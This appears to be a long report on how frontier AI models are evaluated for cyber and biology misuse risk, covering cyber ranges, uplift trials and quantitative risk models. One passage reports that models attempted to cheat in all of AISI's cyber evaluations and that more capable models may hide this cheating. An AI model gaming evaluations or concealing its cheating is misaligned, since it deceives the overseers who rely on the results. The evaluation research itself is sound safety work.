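The Last Ones is an easy target by professional standards. After Mythos Preview completed it, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include an attack path.

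On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate on this range of at least about 74% (the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval).

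*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with access to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no hints about how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is therefore not typical.

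Completion rates went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp increase over GPT-5.6 Sol in separate tests. The range result alone does not show how much the underlying ability changed, because a score of zero does not measure how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing. A model that nearly always gets stuck at one late obstacle can score the same as one that never gets started.

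### What a completed run proves

A single completed run shows that a model can chain together all the steps of an attack on that network by itself. Inferring this from solved puzzles, however many, would require an assumption about how the steps combine. A failed run is weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because the failure might come from a small budget, poor elicitation or bad luck.

A model might appear to succeed by exploiting a fault in the test software instead of attacking the network. AISI found attempts to cheat in all of its cyber evaluations, and it reads the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating published results. As far as it knows, no cheating in those results has gone undetected, but it expects more capable models to find less obvious ways to cheat or to try harder to hide it.

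How much a genuine success shows about real attacks depends on the network. After the first completions of The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, whereas OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Zero Energy is much closer to that standard, since NCSC staff helped review the network's security design. Neither range tests whether members of the public could get the same help. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the runs measure the models' ability rather than what the released product will do.

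### Missing defenders

The largest remaining difference from real networks is that nobody responds to the attack. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It promised ranges with monitoring, detection software and real-time response. Zero Energy provides part of this by running automated protection on its machines, but according to Zorz it has no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents.

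Because of this omission, attackers of different ability can get the same score. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice about 20% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. Both Astra models scored 100% on Zero Energy, but under these invented conditions the faster one would succeed nearly twenty times as often. A real attacker might also work more slowly to stay hidden, which would change both figures.

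Adding defenders makes the test harder to pass and harder to interpret. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that assessments now probably need defenders because simpler settings no longer challenge the models. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against an excellent security team may still succeed against the average company. Evaluators would have to report who was defending, just as they now need to report the token budget.

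Other simplifications in Zero Energy have mixed effects. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Both make the attack easier. The network is also small and has no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. These differences could make the attack easier or harder, because an intruder in a real company would have more to search through but might also find a forgotten machine or someone to deceive.

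### Routes the designers did not plan

A range can also understate what a model can do. The Last Ones has a fixed entry point and a planted sequence of weaknesses, and its score is the number of steps completed along that sequence, which makes models easy to compare. But a model that is poor at one planted step may be good at an alternative that a real network might offer, and it will get stuck if the designers didn't build that alternative. Evaluators could then be wrongly reassured by a low step count that reflects only a mismatch between the model and the chosen route.

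Irregular deals with this by building its scenarios around attack trees, which map out branching routes and the conditions for taking each one. A model can then make progress along any of these branches, but not along a route the designers didn't think of. AISI went further with Zero Energy by not planting a route, and the models found their own. But this leaves evaluators without the ready-made list of steps that made partial progress easy to count on The Last Ones.

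Unplanned routes can also inflate a model's results. An error in setting up Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Their success therefore does not show that they could have broken into those outer systems. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and finding them is part of an attacker's skill, but evaluators cannot judge how hard a range is until they know which mistakes they have left in it.

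## Measuring what people can do with a model's help

A cyber range tests a model working alone. In biology, someone usually still has to do the laboratory work by hand, so evaluators also need to know how much a model helps a person. They measure this with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one.

### How an uplift study works

The most reliable design is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the model, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model rather than from differences between the people. Not every uplift study is randomised. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" because it specifies neither the design nor what the study estimates. The paper recommends that researchers instead name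 the AI system, the alternative they compare it with, the outcome and the group of people.

Each of these choices affects the result. The control group usually uses the internet because, as Anthropic reasons, evaluators should compare a model with the most easily available alternative. If the control group had only a textbook, the model would get credit for information that a search engine also supplies. The time allowed also matters, because hardly anyone learns a laboratory technique in an afternoon, even with help, and a control group with unlimited time might eventually catch up.

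Choosing the task is harder, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe what they learned from a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They want a harmless stand-in task to be, in order of importance:

- safe, so that no likely mistake creates a hazard;
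- resolving, meaning that few or no people can complete it without a model;
- representative of what an attacker in the threat model would have to do;
- segmented, so that people who fail one part can still attempt the next;
- objective, so that success depends on a measurement and not on an observer's opinion.

A task can also be so hard that almost nobody finishes it, even with a model. Researchers then learn very little from comparing completion rates and have to rely on partial progress. This happened in the largest laboratory trial so far.

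### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so not all were new to the subject.

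Random assignment gave 76 participants the internet only and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

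Three core tasks together represented building a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. A warm-up task tested how well participants handled small volumes of liquid, and a fifth task tested how well they measured genetic material. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

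| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues had chosen the last row in advance as their main outcome. Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. If models made no difference, at least four of the nine finishers would be in the model group by chance about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

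People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference on its own (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and having a model might have affected who kept attending. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

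The intermediate steps show the clearest sign of help. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their Bayesian analysis, which calculates how probable an effect is given the data and some mild starting assumptions, put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. But the steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A group that is better at getting started will therefore tend to lead at every step after that.

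DNA assembly was the exception at the final step. It required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

### Why nine completions settle so little

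Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two people could change the result. With one more finisher in the model group and one fewer in the internet group, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, which might have been reported as a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the rate with models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

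Hong and colleagues had expected much higher completion rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, and chose the number of participants to give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI models succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, both analyses are consistent with modest help and make a very large effect unlikely.

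Individual ability may have mattered more than access to a model. Based on the percentages in the table, about 14 people with models produced the virus, 12 assembled the DNA, and four did both. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have done both. The main outcome therefore depended on a few people who were good at several things, and on which group they were randomly assigned to.

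The completion rates were lower than nearly all forecasters expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists, and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Even for beginners working without a model, the virologists predicted a success rate more than four times the actual one.

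### Large gains on written tasks

In the same month, February 2026, a team from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study seems to support the opposite conclusion. It gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Some were multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and others involved programming or planning. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

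The study had two groups of novices. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 novices had technical backgrounds and did the programming and planning tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 to work with or without models. Participants with models could use several at once and compare the models' answers.

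Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, so people with models gave correct answers about three and a half times as often. The effect is still very large, and the interval excludes a small one.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
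|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. These results show that a novice with a model can give better quick answers than an expert without one, but experts with more time or the same models might do better.

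On one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, models made no clear difference. The internet group averaged 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the published paper the problem was based on, so nobody had to find it. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift from a model on a task like this comes from finding the right source, and it shrinks when people already have that source.

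Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. Some participants presumably rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. Novices with models did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1%.

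### How both results can be right

The difference comes mainly from what counts as success. On a written test, a novice can submit the model's correct answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they still have to carry it out, with cells that may die and equipment they have never used. The difference cannot come from one study having had much better models, because both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

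A large gain in knowledge can produce only a small rise in the number of people who complete a task. Suppose the task requires a workable plan and the skill to carry it out, and only one person in ten has the skill. If the internet gives 60% of people a workable plan, 6% will succeed. If a model raises that 60% to 90%, 9% will succeed. The model has removed three-quarters of the planning failures, but the completion rate has risen by only three percentage points, which a trial with 153 people would probably not detect.

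Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

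Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only digital tasks and call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two papers, treats them as the most rigorous attempts yet to base the biosecurity debate on empirical evidence.

Under this explanation, knowledge can still help an attacker. In the example above, it would raise the chance of success from 60% to 90% for a person who already has the skill.

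### Smaller trials and newer models

The Los Alamos pilot also took place in a laboratory, but with ten employees. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. They tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which took three days. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without completed all three days. After second attempts, the totals rose to four and three. A chemical test then confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

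In the end, the number of successes in the two groups differed by one. Two people in the internet group succeeded, so the difference would not have been statistically significant even if all five people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more similar. They present the result as consistent with uplift, not as proof of it.

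They learned more from watching people work. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Because of experiences like this, they argue that researchers should record in detail where people go wrong rather than expect a single yes-or-no answer from a statistical test. That is sensible advice for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold will find a description of mistakes hard to use without some estimate of how often people succeed.

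Anthropic's own trials test how well people can plan. In the trials for its May 2025 models, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The institute listed no comparable trial by any of the six other developers it reviewed in July 2025.

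People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical mistakes, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. Zhang and colleagues note that this trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. Anthropic acted on this evidence about written plans more than six months before anyone published a large laboratory trial.

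In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview, this time with PhD-level biologists writing virology protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the group with the most autonomous version of the model. Another summary puts the control group at 0.37, which would still leave a large gap. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

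A plan with four critical failures would not work, so the average plan was still far from usable. But an average can hide a steep change in the small share of plans with no critical failures. If failures occurred independently and at random, a drop in the average from 6.6 to 4.3 would raise that share tenfold, from about 0.14% to about 1.4%. Real failures are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, so readers would need the actual number of plans with no critical failures to judge the danger.

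The UK's AI Security Institute has also run internal laboratory studies and found that novices with model access can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Their success counts as uplift only if novices without a model do worse, and in the Active Site trial more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

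No one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026, although Active Site says it is committed to running one. After learning the first result, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those are small increases, given how fast test scores have risen.

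### A cyber trial that dated within months

The clearest example of an outdated trial is a cybersecurity study. AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to test whether AI models help people with limited skills carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

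The results resemble those of the Active Site trial. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI, and most of the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, models raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Models helped novices most at the beginning, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this gave them enough basic skill and motivation to carry on. For novices in biology, too, the clearest gain was in getting started.

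Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands by themselves. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The person running it needed no knowledge of hacking and only had to make simple requests and occasionally help when a process froze. At least one of the solutions was easier than it should have been, because one model used progress that another had already made on the target.

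By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, models could already do what its participants could not. The trial may have measured the models of 2025 accurately, but anyone who read the report as a description of current risk would have been badly misled. Evaluators can detect this error with little effort by giving the trial's tasks to each new model and checking whether it can now do them alone.

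The biology result has not necessarily become outdated in the same way. The cyber trial measured people using a chatbot, and the main change since then is that models can carry out the attack themselves, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. Models have not taken over the physical work in a typical biology laboratory to the same extent. Automated laboratories could change that, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the operation of AI-powered ones as a concern.

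Refusals complicate the comparison further. Half of the people with AI in the RAND trial met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, 89.6% of people with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, although some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Active Site avoided the problem by having the safety classifiers switched off.

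### Unpractised users and mild tasks

A trial measures a model and its users together, so it can't distinguish poor use of a good model from a poor model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Models working alone outperformed novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, which is another sign of this problem. An attacker who practised for months might get much better results from the same model.

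The evidence on whether practice helps is unclear. People in the Active Site trial who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the amount of use is a crude measure, since people who are stuck also ask more questions. Hong and colleagues accept that their trial may have underestimated what more proficient novices could achieve, and that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices.

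The stand-in task introduces errors in both directions. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, kept the tasks separate, simplified some of them and used a virus generally considered easier to make than influenza. These choices make a beginner's chance of success look higher than it would be in a real attempt. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and models might help with the parts the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could make a dangerous virus, and the difference between the groups could overstate or understate how much models help.

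Participants in the Active Site trial unavoidably knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members built the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered the main outcome before the trial began.

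Hong and colleagues changed one success criterion after the trial ended. They lowered the amount of virus required for success by a factor of five because the small quantities of material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They made the change before they knew which samples came from which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

### Whether to study novices or experts

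Critics of novice trials argue that uplift to trained people matters more. Most of Active Site's participants failed because they lacked hands-on skill, which a trained biologist already has. A trained biologist can also tell when a model is wrong and knows what to ask next. If models make anyone newly dangerous, trained people will probably be among the first, and trials of beginners would show the danger only later. Trained people could also attempt attacks that no beginner could, such as those involving new agents, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds cover.

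One reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. Few people have advanced training in virology, and those who do have careers and reputations to lose, whereas a model that gives beginners the same ability gives it to a vast number of people. Help can also matter more to a novice, who may be unable to succeed without it, than to an expert, who would only save time. Several developers also define their thresholds in terms of people with basic training, so they need evidence about such people to apply those thresholds.

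Whether novices or experts contribute more risk depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose there are 100 novice would-be attackers for every expert, and a model raises the expert's chance of success from 20% to 40%, which adds 0.2 expected successes. If the model also raises each novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the novices together add only 0.1, and experts matter more. If it raises each novice's chance to 1% instead, they add 0.9, and novices matter more. A trial like Active Site's is too small to distinguish these two cases, because measuring success rates this low would take many thousands of participants. Expected successes also don't account for how much worse an expert's attack might be.

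Evidence conflicts on whether less skilled or more skilled people gain more from a model's help. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical users, but the difference was not significant. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams with AI did better than those without it, while less skilled teams with AI did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed from the others from the start. Hack The Box, which published the figures, also ran the competition.

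In the Active Site trial, previous biology experience did not significantly change how much models helped with cell culture. But 84% of the participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so this result is not evidence about experts. The Mythos Preview trial involved people with advanced training and found large gains, but only in written plans. The most important missing evidence is a laboratory trial with trained biologists, which nobody seems to have published. Researchers could begin with people trained in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

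### Lessons from running a trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site paper, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He has written there that the trial's result was very informative because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial found that models added 15 percentage points, that result would now be easier to interpret.

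Righetti's main worry is timing. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the trial took eight weeks to run and kept four people busy for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. When models did worse than experts on biology tests, developers could use those tests to help rule out danger quickly. Now that models beat experts on most of them, he thinks developers need trials as well.

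He proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any particular release, to check whether the faster tests still mean what developers think they mean. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large trials to find exactly where models help people, then building tests of those points that evaluators can run on every new model.

Righetti's proposal assumes that a developer can correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a released model helps novices more than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that this does not work for a release that cannot be undone. A developer that lets people download a model's weights would therefore need the trial results before release.

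Righetti expected people to see money as a bigger obstacle than it is. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs little. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, especially people who can organise such a trial, and Righetti wants developers and governments to pool their efforts in a few dedicated teams.

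Trials with experts will be even harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, so that they can improve the methods before the results are urgently needed.

He also warns against treating trials as conclusive. They may underestimate a model if participants are slow to learn how to use it, or if other people later build tools that make it more useful. Developers should not wait for a trial to show danger before they start work on safeguards, because filters that block dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that started only after a trial had found substantial uplift would have to withdraw the model or leave it without adequate protection in the meantime.

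## Estimating expected harm from test scores

Benchmarks, cyber ranges and trials measure what a model or its users can do, but not how much harm would follow. Google DeepMind, however, states its misuse thresholds in terms of expected harm. Some researchers therefore try to calculate expected harm from test results, so that developers and regulators can compare it with a numerical limit. Aviation already has such limits. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

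The most developed method comes from SaferAI, which also rated the developers' frameworks. The goal of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is to let evaluators say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

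The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each combines an attacker, a target and a route, such as a small ransomware gang that breaks into small companies through flaws in their websites.
2. **Split each scenario into risk factors.** These are the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is split further into the steps of the attack.
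3. **Estimate a baseline.** This gives each factor a value for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** These are measurable signs, such as benchmark scores, that researchers use to estimate how AI changes each factor.
5. **Ask experts to estimate uplift.** For each factor and each level of the indicator, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
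6. **Combine the estimates by simulation.** A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with different draws and different experts.

The simulation matters because uncertainty grows when factors are multiplied. If each of four factors could be anywhere from half to twice its best guess, their product could be anywhere from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the central estimate. The simulation shows how likely those extremes are.

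*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Its baselines come from threat reports, police and government agencies, and past cases. An expert reviewed each baseline. The data are poor because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

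### How a score becomes a "hardest task solved"

Experts would struggle to judge how much a model that scores 55% on a hacking benchmark would help a ransomware gang. The researchers therefore show them a specific task and ask them to assume it is the hardest one the model can solve. The experts then estimate the chance that attackers with that model would succeed at one step of the attack.

This requires a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, provides one because it records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report, has no such measure, so the researchers ranked its tasks with the help of an AI model and had a security expert check part of the ranking.

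Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers also need a rule for converting a model's results into a single hardest task. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treat the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder.

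The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore apply to a hypothetical model with much more even skills. The rule could understate the danger of attacks that depend on one of the harder skills and overstate the danger of those that depend on reliability at easy tasks.

The conversion also loses detail because the human experts judged only five tasks per benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench results corresponded to a task that took the fastest human team 45 minutes, but the nearest easier task the experts had judged took 11 minutes. Their estimate for the best models of the time therefore described a noticeably weaker model.

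### The same tasks, two interpretations

An earlier pilot study shows how experts make these judgements. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts about a single step in a criminal gang's attack on a large American company, creating and deploying malware after a successful phishing email. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the gang would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

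The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. For each of five Cybench tasks, they read a description, made an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. The table gives the range of final estimates for the first four tasks.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
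| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Overall, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They put the chance at 40% to 65% for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

The two groups disagreed about what the tasks meant. The first reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second replied that the challenges are isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A more precise benchmark score would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't help, and that researchers need tests closer to the attack step itself, such as uplift studies.

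The figures come from very few people. Nine experts took part, but two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two more for misunderstanding the question. The last row of the table therefore contains three estimates from one group and two from the other. The discussions may also have made each group look more united than it was. One expert in the second group first answered 75% for the easiest task, then lowered this to 30%.

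Difficulty for humans was also an imperfect guide to usefulness for attackers. One expert lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% when moving from the 42-minute task to the 123-minute one, because the longer task seemed more tedious than creative. Some participants, however, felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

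The later study required far more estimates. For the scenario of ransomware against small companies, each expert had to judge ten factors at five levels of ability, for a total of 50 sets of estimates. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

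In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, unless the human experts' estimates were too high.

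With the best models of late 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for amateur phishing. It rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios.

Estimated risk fell below the baseline in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' answers raised the possibility that AI tools mislead or hinder attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which included a small chance of very high values that raised the average. Leaving those values out lowered the estimated risk even where the best guess hardly changed. That part of the fall comes from how the model answered the questions and is not evidence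 about attackers.

The human experts sometimes expected sudden changes in how much a model would help. For breaking into a network, they thought a model that could solve only the easier tasks would help very little, one that could solve somewhat harder tasks would help much more, and further gains would add little. This pattern makes a threshold useful, although here it is only a forecast.

The experts also doubted that the benchmarks were relevant to some factors. In the baseline, about 30% of victims pay the ransom, and many experts found it hard to say how a model's skill with software flaws would change this. Some thought a model might find more damaging data or write more persuasive threats. Others replied that payment depends on company policy and professional negotiators. When discussing the number of attackers, some argued that the main obstacle for newcomers was getting accepted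 by an established ransomware group, one of which had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The method still requires a number for each factor, so an estimate based on a weakly related benchmark can look the same as any other.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact figures for decisions. By July 2026, the top score on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, was also about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator for that reason. They still counted the other benchmark, BountyBench, as unsaturated because models had solved at most 5 of its 47 tasks on the first attempt. For the factors tied to Cybench, leading models are already near the top of the scale, and the method has no higher level for stronger models.

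### A formula for all cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to cybercrime as a whole. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI's share is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. This share is then multiplied by a number for how widely available the model is. The number is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, 2 for one whose weights anyone can download, and close to 0 for one that only its developer uses.

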